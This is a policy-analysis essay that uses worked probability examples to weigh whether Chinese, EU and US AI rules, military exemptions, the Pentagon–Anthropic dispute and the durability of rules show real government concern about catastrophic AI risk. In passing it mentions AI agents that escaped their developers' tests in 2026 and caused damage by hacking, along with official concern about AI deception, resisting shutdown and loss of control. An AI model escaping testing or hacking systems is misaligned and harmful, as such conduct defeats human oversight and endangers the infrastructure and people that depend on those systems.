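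An analyst who reads enough documents will also find an alarming clause somewhere. If an unconcerned government has a 5 percent chance of including each of 20 alarming items, independently, it has a 64 percent chance of including at least one. A concerned government would almost certainly include one, so finding at least one raises the estimated probability that a government is concerned from 0.30 to only about 0.40. This is a reason to be cautious about TC260's very long list of risks, although its passages on deception and shutdown cite reported incidents and look less like padding than the rest.

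### China's export-control draft

China's most ambiguous rule is a draft from 16 October 2026, in which the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to the country's catalogue of export bans and restrictions. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, counts 14 technologies that would be banned from export and 26 that would require an export licence.

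For the most advanced models, the licence requirement would cover the trained weights and private know-how such as source code and training methods. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least 2 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), or it ranked in the world's top ten on one of several measures. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the parameter threshold.

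The commerce ministry justified the draft on safety grounds. Its spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, warned of technologies that let AI write and modify malicious code by itself. The spokesperson said these technologies could threaten "the shared security of humanity" in the hands of non-state groups, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control.

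A worried government could well want such controls. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied abroad, and a terrorist group could remove the developer's safeguards. The Biden administration used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its own short-lived export rule of January 2025, and the Chinese ministry said it had consulted international practice.

But the draft also keeps valuable technology in China. It covers solar modules and gene therapies as well as AI. Experts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said it was needed to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". Officials and experts cited in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) gave both national security and the protection of core technologies as reasons.

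The catalogue also has a commercial history. Beijing added algorithms to it in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue's more recent use, mainly for rare earths, magnets and batteries, as a way to gain leverage over countries that depend on Chinese production. In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors said that by targeting industries where China has a growing edge, Beijing was signalling that it would not "stand still" while relations with the West were steadier.

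One provision of the draft would require owners to register an export before passing control of a covered technology to a foreigner. It would apply to deals like Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities had that deal reversed after a security review. Foreign ownership matters a great deal to a government that wants to keep its best companies, but it has little to do with whether a model is dangerous.

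The draft's exemptions help to separate the two motives. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and websites. This makes sense on safety grounds, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut off a customer who misuses them. Technology already released openly would also fall outside the controls, and the ministry promised automatic licences for exports connected with open-source development. These provisions are much harder to justify on safety grounds, because anyone can download an open model, including terrorists.

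The top-ten rule is odd for the same reason. A model can qualify on safety performance, among other measures, so a developer could need a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world. A government that mainly feared catastrophe would presumably want other countries to have the methods behind such a model, while one guarding its industrial secrets would protect those methods along with the rest.

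Chinese leaders may not recognise the distinction that foreign analysts are trying to draw between protecting national security and protecting intellectual property. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". An official who accepts this can sincerely describe a measure that keeps model designs in China as a security measure.

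The draft is therefore weak evidence of concern. If a concerned government would have issued it with probability 0.6 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.5 (these numbers are also invented), the analyst's estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.34. The licensing decisions could be much more informative. If the ministry stopped a Chinese company from openly releasing a popular model because tests showed that it helped people make biological weapons, China would lose foreign users and gain little besides safety.

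### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September 2026, a month before the draft, State Security Minister Chen Yixin set out his own view of AI in a magazine run by the CAC, China's internet regulator. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* describes his article as one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the technology's dangers.

Chen's article lists six risks:

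- hostile forces using deepfakes and automated accounts to attack the political system;
- cheaper and more powerful cyberattacks;
- espionage and leaks of data;
- foreign monopolies and technology controls;
- disruption of social governance, including biased algorithms and unclear liability;
- a transformation of warfare.

Chen puts the threat to the Party first, calling it "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security" (translated in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026). He then turns to cyberattacks, naming two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in which AI finds software flaws on an industrial scale and endangers critical infrastructure.

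Part of Chen's article concerns something close to catastrophic risk, since an attack on power stations or hospitals could kill many people. But none of his six risks is AI escaping human control. He blames foreign spies, hostile forces and unnamed countries that hoard technology. A rule based on the article might require security reviews and monitoring that would also help against a dangerous model, and a foreign observer could not tell from the rule which threat had led to it.

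The omission is less revealing because Chen is a state security minister, whose job is to worry about enemies before rogue software. He also called for faster legislation on AI research and development. In the opening of the article, translated in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he called innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement".

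Xi himself has been more direct. Xinhua reports that he called for AI to remain under human control at all times, and for timely improvements to measures against loss of control, at the World AI Conference in July 2026. He was speaking at an international event, though, and in the same speech he criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, a complaint Chinese officials make about American export controls.

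Statements for a Chinese audience are better evidence, and some suggest concern. In 2025 Xi warned the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges, according to Singer and Sheehan. The Party's main economic policy document of 2024 had called for a system to supervise AI safety. In an interview for Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), Matt Sheehan noted that this passage was about public safety, not content control, and that official explanations grouped AI with large industrial accidents.

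An industrial accident is much less severe than the end of human control. When Colville asked what China's top leaders understood about AI's capabilities, Sheehan replied, "we don't really know." He could only name scientists they listened to, such as Andrew Yao.

### When leaders sign what others want

The discussion so far has treated the government as having one mind. Robert Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described leaders as playing two games at once. At one table they bargain with foreign governments, and at the other with the legislators, ministries and interest groups whose support they need at home. An agreement has to be acceptable at both tables. Putnam called the agreements that could win enough support at home a leader's "win-set".

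His theory is about international agreements, but domestic rules involve the same bargaining at home. Suppose one president thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy, and rates a safety bill's drawbacks at 4 and its benefits at 0. A veto would lose 6 in political support, so this president signs. Another president is frightened of catastrophe and rates the bill's benefits at 5 and its drawbacks at 4. Signing would also lose 3 in support from a powerful ministry, so this president vetoes it. An observer who inferred beliefs from signatures would be wrong about both presidents.

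A leader's apparent reluctance can also mislead. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, seemed to give in to foreign demands to stimulate his country's economy. Putnam reports that Schmidt privately favoured the policy and let himself be pushed. A president who complains about safety laws while signing them may similarly be performing for supporters who dislike regulation.

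The history of the EU's AI Act shows how far a law can depart from what some governments want. ChatGPT was released when the Act was already well advanced, so the drafters had to rethink how to treat general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead. All three still approved the final text in February 2024, including the duties on systemic risk. They may have changed their minds, or they may have preferred an imperfect law to being blamed for blocking it.

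In California, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice after vetoing SB 1047, and SB 53 followed many of the recommendations in their June 2025 report. This gave him a law he could defend to both its supporters and the industry, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. President Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies is just as ambiguous, since he signed it after months of public alarm and five weeks before the midterm elections.

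Ministries do much of this bargaining in China. Sheehan told Colville that until mid-2023 AI regulation was mostly about managing public opinion, which the leadership left to the CAC. Other parts of the bureaucracy then objected that China could not sacrifice its AI industry to censorship. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar, summed up the softer approach with a phrase familiar in Party circles: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

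The Interim Measures of 2023 therefore reflect a compromise between agencies more than Xi's views. From then on, Sheehan says, the Politburo and the Party's Central Committee wanted a more direct role in AI policy. Later rules should be somewhat better evidence of what top leaders think, though ministries still draft them. Before ChatGPT, according to Sheehan, only the science ministry had mentioned loss of human control. That ministry is also one of the two behind the export-control draft, but it helps manage the whole catalogue, so its involvement shows little about why AI was added.

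Ordinary people have some influence in China as well. Samm Sacks writes that Chinese rules often follow public incidents, because the Party has to appear responsive to keep power. When Baidu introduced driverless taxis in Wuhan, protests by taxi drivers caught the leadership's attention. Chinese courts have also ruled for people who sued after losing their jobs to AI. A rule prompted by such a protest would be evidence to a foreign government that Beijing fears unrest.

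### What the public thinks

Polls show widespread worry about AI among Americans. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61 percent said AI posed risks to humanity, and 22 percent disagreed. The Pew Research Center reported in September 2025 that 50 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup poll published the same month, 80 percent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

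An American politician could support a safety law just because of these poll numbers, so the law is weaker evidence of what the politician believes. The polls also don't show that voters want protection from catastrophe in particular. Gallup's question combined safety with data security, and people who told Pew they were concerned could have been thinking of jobs, fraud or their children's homework.

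The Chinese public appears much more positive about AI than the American public. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. If Chinese leaders face less public pressure for AI rules, a Chinese rule on catastrophic risk should be better evidence of official concern than an identical American one.

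The inference is reasonable but not very secure. Ipsos's respondents in China are more urban, educated and online than the population as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology the government promotes. Someone can also enjoy AI products and still fear what a much more powerful system would do, and Ipsos did not ask about that fear.

### Does the leader's mind matter?

A foreign government wants to know what the other country will do, and it may not need to know what that country's leader believes to predict this. Voters or legislators who insist on caution can restrain a leader who sees no danger.

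In the earlier game, the chance *p* that a rival would be cautious could not exceed the chance that the rival was concerned, because an unconcerned rival always raced. Domestic pressure removes that limit. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that the rival leader is concerned and would be cautious. Suppose also that 40 percent of unconcerned leaders would face enough pressure at home to be cautious anyway. Then

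*p* = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58,

which is above the one half that a fearful government needs before it will risk caution itself. The observer has learned nothing new about the leader's mind, yet the better choice has changed from racing to caution.

Putnam's theory also supports this reply. He distinguished leaders who break an agreement by choice from those who break it because they can't get it accepted at home. A Chinese negotiator has reason to fear that an American president will promise restraint and then fail to get it through Congress. Broad public support for safety rules makes such a failure less likely, whatever the president thinks.

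However, public pressure reassures a rival government only if it would restrain dangerous AI development. Taxi drivers who want protection from driverless cars won't necessarily object if their government trains a more dangerous model. American voters who are angry about data centres might slow development by blocking construction, which would reassure Beijing, but they might also be satisfied with cheaper electricity. Chinese leaders can suppress public demands rather than meet them, so an American analyst should expect public pressure to restrain Beijing less reliably than it restrains Washington.

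Political pressure also works only on decisions that people can see. Voters can punish a president for repealing an audit law or vetoing a popular bill, but they won't hear about a decision to continue a secret training run after a worrying test result in time to punish it. A foreign government can therefore reasonably rely on the other country's domestic politics for duties that companies carry out in public, but it still has to judge what officials believe when a few of them make choices in private.

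## What do military and security exemptions reveal?

Armies and intelligence agencies may make some of the most dangerous undisclosed decisions about AI, yet the rules of the EU, China, South Korea and the US states largely exempt them. A suspicious observer could conclude that none of these governments really fears losing control of AI, because each exempts the users most likely to risk it. But the exemptions also have more ordinary explanations.

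### What the laws leave out

| Law | What it leaves out | Does it cover a frontier model with both civilian and military uses? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI with exclusively military, defence or national security purposes | Yes, but not the military's own use of it |
| China's Interim Measures | AI that nobody offers to the mainland public | Only the version offered to the public |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for national defence or security | Yes, if it meets the criteria for high-performance AI |
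| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Risks from lawful federal activity | Yes, but the developer can ignore risks from lawful federal use |

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A company that sells the same frontier model to hospitals and to an air force therefore keeps its duties on systemic risk, because the model also has civilian uses. Modulos' *AI governance for defense and national security*, a page from a compliance software company, adds that the Act applies to a military system if someone later reuses it for civilian purposes. But the Act still excludes the air force's own use, and it would also exclude a model that a defence ministry trained purely for itself.

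China's Interim Measures exempt companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The exemption doesn't mention the army, but under it a company that runs a public chatbot and also supplies China's armed forces has duties for the chatbot and none for the military version. This reveals almost nothing about fear of catastrophe, because the waived duties mostly concern what the public sees.

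South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security, and it leaves the details of this exemption to a presidential decree. So if Naver sold a model to both banks and the army, the Act would still cover it. But the government could probably widen the exemption somewhat by changing the decree, without parliament's approval.

The American state laws cover a frontier model whoever buys it, so a developer that sells one to the US Defense Department keeps its usual duties, except that it doesn't have to assess catastrophic risks that arise from the federal government's lawful activity, such as connecting the model to weapons. It is less clear whether this exception applies if the model escapes its military user's control, because a model acting by itself is not obviously a government activity.

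In the text in AGORA, California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A classified contract that forbade a company to disclose accidents could presumably override the company's duty to report them to California. An earlier version of Illinois's SB 315 has no such clause, but it regulates only nongovernmental organisations and individuals, so it would not cover a model that the Pentagon trained itself.

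### Why the exemptions look suspicious

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most companies to take risks with AI. An enemy may act within seconds, so it is tempting to let a machine make decisions. Military software can also have access to weapons and to other countries' networks, and secrecy makes outsiders less likely to notice a model behaving strangely. An official who believed that AI might escape human control would presumably want the strictest rules where it could do the most damage.

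Governments often exempt their armed forces from civilian safety law, which weakens this argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power stations but not the reactors in the navy's submarines, and people don't take this as a sign that the US government is unconcerned about reactor accidents. Military aircraft likewise fly without the civil certificates that airliners need.

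Suppose that a concerned government writing an AI safety law would exempt its military with probability 0.90, and an unconcerned one with probability 0.98 (these numbers are invented). An analyst whose estimate of concern had reached 0.46 on seeing the law would then lower it only to

(0.46 × 0.90) / (0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.98) ≈ 0.44.

A law without the exemption would be far more informative. The concerned government would be five times as likely as the other to write such a law (0.10 against 0.02), so the estimate would rise from 0.46 to 0.81.

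### Competence and secrecy

The EU can say that it had to exempt military uses because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. *Recital 24* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cites that article to justify the exemption, along with the special character of European defence policy.

But this doesn't explain the whole exemption. The European Commission originally proposed to exclude only systems "exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a 2022 briefing by the civil society group ECNL. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* reports that negotiators settled the wider wording late in their talks, and argues that it contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applied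 when a government made telecoms companies hand over data for national security. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts security uses even when a private company carries them out.

The member states therefore seem to have taken a broader exemption than they needed, which suggests slightly less concern than if the EU had simply lacked the legal power to regulate military and security uses. But they may have been thinking mainly of surveillance by intelligence agencies, which has little to do with loss of control.

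American states have a better justification for military exemptions, since they have no authority over the armed forces and a state law that tried to regulate the Pentagon would probably fail in court. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators there added their exemption by amendment, in a round of changes that also narrowed other parts of the bill. Legal advice, lobbying or both may have prompted the exemption.

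Divided powers can't explain a military exemption in China. Xi Jinping leads the Party, the state and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so he could apply the same AI rules to everyone. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) doesn't command the army, so its rules reveal little about what Xi has ordered elsewhere.

Secrecy is a good reason to exempt armies from disclosing information publicly, but not from every duty. An enemy might learn how a weapon fails from a public incident report, but not from a confidential one sent to an official with clearance. American state legislators have already considered this problem for companies. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, and the Illinois bill lets them require auditors to read sensitive material on site and limit the notes they take. A government that feared losing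 control of military AI could make similar arrangements inside its defence ministry without mentioning them in a civilian law.

### Do internal military rules fill the gap?

The Pentagon issued its internal directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The military must test autonomous weapons under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before fielding. The directive also includes a principle that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

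These requirements are evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Washington exempted its military in order to leave it unrestrained. But they leave large gaps. The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to allow a weapon that picks its own targets, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2023 version excludes cyber tools, although the AI agents that escaped their developers' tests in 2026 did their damage by hacking. Because it covers only weapons, it also does not apply to training frontier models or using them on an agency's internal network.

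The directive is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because even an army that never thought about catastrophe would want weapons that don't fire on its own troops.

American security agencies also help oversee companies' models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes an executive order that set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the regime covers. The agency has the expertise to recognise dangerous models, though it also has its own reasons to want them.

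Outsiders know much less about Chinese military practice. The PLA appears to have published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. The most informative document is a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. It described an unacceptable weapon as one that kills without human intervention, that nobody can stop once it has started, that attacks indiscriminately, and that can learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations.

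The passages on stopping and learning come closer to describing loss of control than anything in the American directive. But a weapon apparently has to have all these features to count as unacceptable. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little by renouncing it. China's joint statement with Biden on nuclear weapons shows what Beijing will promise another government, but it doesn't show what rules bind Chinese officers. American analysts who find no public Chinese rule should hardly change their estimate of China's concern, because the PLA would probably keep such rules secret.

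### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

In 2026 the US government showed more directly which limits it would not accept. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

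After the talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). This let the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Courts have disagreed about the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

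On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one. Foretek (2026) reported in November, in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, that the government had urged the court to refuse.

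Anthropic's limit on weapons bears more closely on catastrophic risk than its other limit does. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that sides with the Pentagon, the company argued that current models are too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. Pentagon officials may have disagreed, or they may have objected to a supplier deciding the matter.

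An official could worry about unreliable weapons and still think the department should decide when a weapon is ready, using its own tests and reviews. PJ Media reports that the court record describes Claude refusing some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved those problems. When the Pentagon argued in court about control of an AI system, it feared interference by the company, not by the model.

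The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" position still placed few limits on autonomous weapons beyond those the department chose to impose on itself. No federal law appears to ban a weapon that picks its own targets, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite.

The government could also have simply ended the contract and bought from another company, but it tried to keep Anthropic out of its contractors' defence work as well. Scott Wallsten, an economist, argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* that every developer learned from the episode which safety commitments would survive political pressure. If he is right, the episode discouraged voluntary limits on military AI, an area where the law sets few.

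This is stronger evidence against concern than the exemptions in the state laws, because federal officials chose to do it and no constitutional rule required it. But a concerned government and an unconcerned one could each have done the same out of anger at a critic. Suppose the probability of this action was 0.30 for a concerned government and 0.45 for an unconcerned one. An analyst who had put the probability that Washington is concerned at 0.30 would then lower it to about 0.22.

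### How much confidence an observer should lose

An ordinary military exemption should barely reduce an observer's confidence that a government is concerned, but it should reduce confidence that the government will be cautious. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 0.44 chance that a rival government is concerned. The analyst believes that a concerned government would certainly restrain its companies but has only an even chance of restraining its military, and that an unconcerned one would restrain neither. If a reckless military programme is enough to cause a catastrophe, the rival must restrain both to count as cautious, so *p*, the chance that it is cautious, is only 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22.

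The reduction should be smaller while companies build the most capable models and sell them to the public, because EU and state laws still cover those models even if a military also buys them. It should be larger if a government starts training frontier models itself or reserves a company's best model for its security agencies. In China, either kind of model would be outside the Interim Measures from the start.

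Governments could restore some of the lost confidence by publishing their military rules on AI, as the Pentagon did for weapons, and extending them to cyber operations and to frontier models on internal networks. A government unconcerned about catastrophic risk would have much less reason to limit its own forces in this way.

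## How long will the rules last?

A rule that the government could repeal next year without penalty would be weak evidence of concern, even if it had no exemptions. Such a rule wouldn't bind the government. It would also be less of a burden than it appears, because most of the burden of an AI rule accumulates year by year, so the total depends on how long the rule lasts.

### The price of a short-lived rule

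Suppose two rules each cost a government 0.8 a year. At the end of each year, one has a 10 percent chance of repeal and the other a 50 percent chance. A rule's expected life in years is one divided by its yearly chance of repeal.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Expected life | Expected total cost | Chance of surviving five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 8 | 59% |
| 50% | 2 years | 1.6 | 3% |

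In the earlier example, an unconcerned government would accept a cost of up to 5 and a concerned one up to 10. Either would enact the two-year rule, but only the concerned government would enact the ten-year rule, even though companies do the same work in the first year under both. This assumes that the government gets its rewards as soon as it passes the rule. That is realistic for praise from voters or trust from a rival, but a benefit such as easier censorship ends when the rule does.

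Governments also know their own plans better than foreigners do. A concerned government may intend to keep a rule for ten years, while an unconcerned one intends to drop it once its rival has relaxed. The same rule then has an expected cost of 8 for the concerned government and 1.6 for the unconcerned one, whereas a costly signal should cost the unconcerned government more. An observer can rule this out only if repeal would be difficult whatever the government intended.

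### Who can undo each kind of rule

The table ranks seven kinds of rule by how hard the legal procedure for undoing them is, starting with the hardest. The order is a rough judgement.

| Instrument | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | The European Commission proposes; the European Parliament and a large majority of member states must agree | Eight months for the AI Act amendments of 2026 |
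| US state statute | The state legislature and governor; Congress can also displace it | Months; New York amended its RAISE Act three months after the governor signed it |
| Chinese law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, under Party leadership | Often a year or more, but a few months if the leadership is in a hurry |
| Chinese departmental measure | The ministries that issued it, or the State Council above them | Months; the 2023 rules on generative AI went from draft to final text in three |
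| Technical standard | The standards committee and the ministry that supervises it | Months to a year; TC260 has reissued its framework every September |
| Executive order | The president alone | A day, as when Trump revoked Biden's order on AI |
| Voluntary accord | Any company or government that signed it | Immediately |

Procedure is an imperfect guide to how long rules last. China's Interim Measures on generative AI are still in force after more than three years, despite their name, while the EU amended its AI Act within two years.

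Rules are especially vulnerable before they take effect, when few companies have spent money on compliance. Colorado postponed its AI Act and then replaced it before it took effect. Illinois's independent audits don't begin until January 2028, so legislators could still drop them before any developer has paid for one.

The most explicit language about loss of control is in TC260's guidance and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and it is among the easiest to remove.

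### The EU's Omnibus of 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI makes the first formal amendments to the AI Act since its adoption, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It became law about eight months later, on 27 July 2026, whereas the original Act took more than three years.

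The EU moved quickly because it faced a deadline and there was broad agreement. Duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in recruitment or border control, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported that negotiators wanted to finish before then. In March the European Parliament backed its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June it approved the final text by a smaller but still comfortable majority of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records. The EU's many veto points protect a law only while some of the institutions want to keep it unchanged.

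*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the European Union's duties for high-risk AI by 16 months, to December 2027, for stand-alone systems and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It attributes the delays to late technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The delay also gives companies more than an extra year to sell high-risk systems that the duties may never cover, because a system already on the market when the duties begin generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly.

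The EU has loosened a rule that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support the development of that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, is therefore not quite right to claim that the EU rolled back nothing already in force.

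Some of the changes made the law stricter. The EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It also gave the AI Office wider powers over products that developers build on their own general-purpose models, including the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties.

The EU left Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk duties, unchanged. This is modest evidence that European governments still wanted the duties, since industry and Washington would have welcomed a cut. But the official reason for the delay hardly applied to frontier developers, who had been able to follow the Code of Practice since July 2025. The EU was also under less pressure from its own industry to weaken the duties, because they applied to few European companies.

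These duties could still weaken without another Omnibus. The Commission can raise the threshold of 10²⁵ operations through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Under the EU's amended text, such an act takes effect without a vote unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend to six. A much higher threshold would free many models from the presumption that they pose systemic risk.

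The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to use an implementing act to approve codes of practice, on the grounds that the codes have "limited legal effect". The four risks named in the Code, including loss of control, therefore remain in a document that its drafters can revise without a parliamentary vote.

### Leaders who change their minds

Even if nobody can repeal a law, the beliefs behind it may change. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use overwhelming AI power to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest fear that an unconvinced adversary might start a war to stop the United States from getting that power.

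Patell and Guest describe one difficulty, a type shift, in which leaders or their aims change after the government has sent its signal. In standard signalling models, a government's type stays fixed. Patell and Guest add a chance that a restrained government becomes aggressive before it achieves dominance. The adversary then holds back only if that chance is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20 percent.

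The problem carries over easily to concern about catastrophic risk. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival government is concerned at 0.63, the figure that two independent rules produced in the earlier example. Suppose also that concerned leaders have a 10 percent chance each year of giving way to unconcerned ones. After three years the estimate is

0.63 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.46,

which is below the one half that the fearful government in the earlier game needs before it will be cautious. The rules are still in force, but they have become out-of-date evidence.

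This calculation leaves out unconcerned leaders who become concerned, who may be fairly common. Patell and Guest suggest that adversaries will expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Fear of AI could easily grow instead, because more capable systems may cause more alarming incidents, as they did in the summer of 2026. Fear could also disappear with good reason, if researchers learned to control very powerful AI. A government that had restrained its companies out of fear would then lose that motive, and its rivals could face an AI that was both controllable and overwhelmingly powerful.

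Patell and Guest point out, though, that a commitment may only need to last until the strategic situation changes, for example because the weaker country catches up. They think continuing diplomacy helps with type shifts (changes in a government's aims), since it keeps supplying new evidence about those aims. Regularly enforcing or strengthening AI rules also provides such evidence.

### A growing temptation

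When power shifts, the gain from breaking a commitment grows until it exceeds any penalty for breaking it. Suppose a government would lose 10 in trade and reputation by breaking a promise not to exploit its lead in AI. If exploiting the lead would gain it 3 today, it keeps the promise. If better AI later raises the gain to 50, it breaks the promise. An aggressive government that foresees this can promise restraint now and wait until breaking the promise is worthwhile.

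In Patell and Guest's model, sunk costs don't reveal that a government is aggressive, because an aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war. A penalty for breaking the promise can make even an aggressive government keep it, but in the basic model the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from domination. Such a penalty doesn't reveal which type the government is.

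Penalties that large would look nothing like a safety law. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if the US government broke its commitment.

A government that fears catastrophe has a reason to keep a safety rule even if no rival can punish it for repeal, because its own recklessness could destroy it. But a large enough prize can outweigh that reason. In the earlier game, the fearful government got 4 from mutual caution and 3 from racing against a cautious rival. If progress in AI raised the 3 to 6, the government would race no matter what its rival did, even though it was just as frightened as before. A power shift therefore does little to weaken a rule as evidence of what a government believes, but it makes that belief a worse guide to what the government will do.

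A company's growth can also weaken a rule that nobody amends. If a developer's revenue grew from $500 million to $50 billion a year, SB 53's maximum fine would be a hundred times smaller as a share of revenue. The EU's maximum fine is a percentage of revenue, so it grows with the company.

### Can law in a one-party state persuade outsiders?

China's promised AI law would rank above its departmental measures, but no Chinese court or opposition party could hold the leadership to a law it no longer wanted. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidential term limit from the constitution, two weeks after the Party published the proposal. An AI law is unlikely to constrain Xi Jinping more than the constitution did.

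Chinese policies can last a long time without much law behind them. The Party introduced the one-child policy around 1980 and kept it until 2015, although China had no national statute on family planning until 2001. The policy survived, despite the great social harm it caused, because successive leaders wanted it. AI policy has been much less steady, with Beijing switching between loose and strict regulation several times since 2017.

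China does have the advantage of stable leadership. Xi has led the country since 2012, while the American presidency has changed hands three times. An American analyst therefore has less reason to expect Beijing's concern about catastrophic risk to change in any given year than a Chinese analyst has to expect Washington's to change. But Xi's successor could abandon his AI rules with little resistance from other institutions.

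A rule's survival is also stronger evidence of concern if the rule is easy to repeal. Suppose that each year, concerned leaders have a 10% chance of repealing a burdensome safety rule and unconcerned leaders have a 50% chance. Each year of survival then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After three years the combined ratio is about 5.8, enough to raise an analyst's estimate of the probability that the leaders are concerned from 30% to 71%. Three years of survival would be weaker evidence in the EU, where unconcerned leaders might want to repeal a rule but be unable to.

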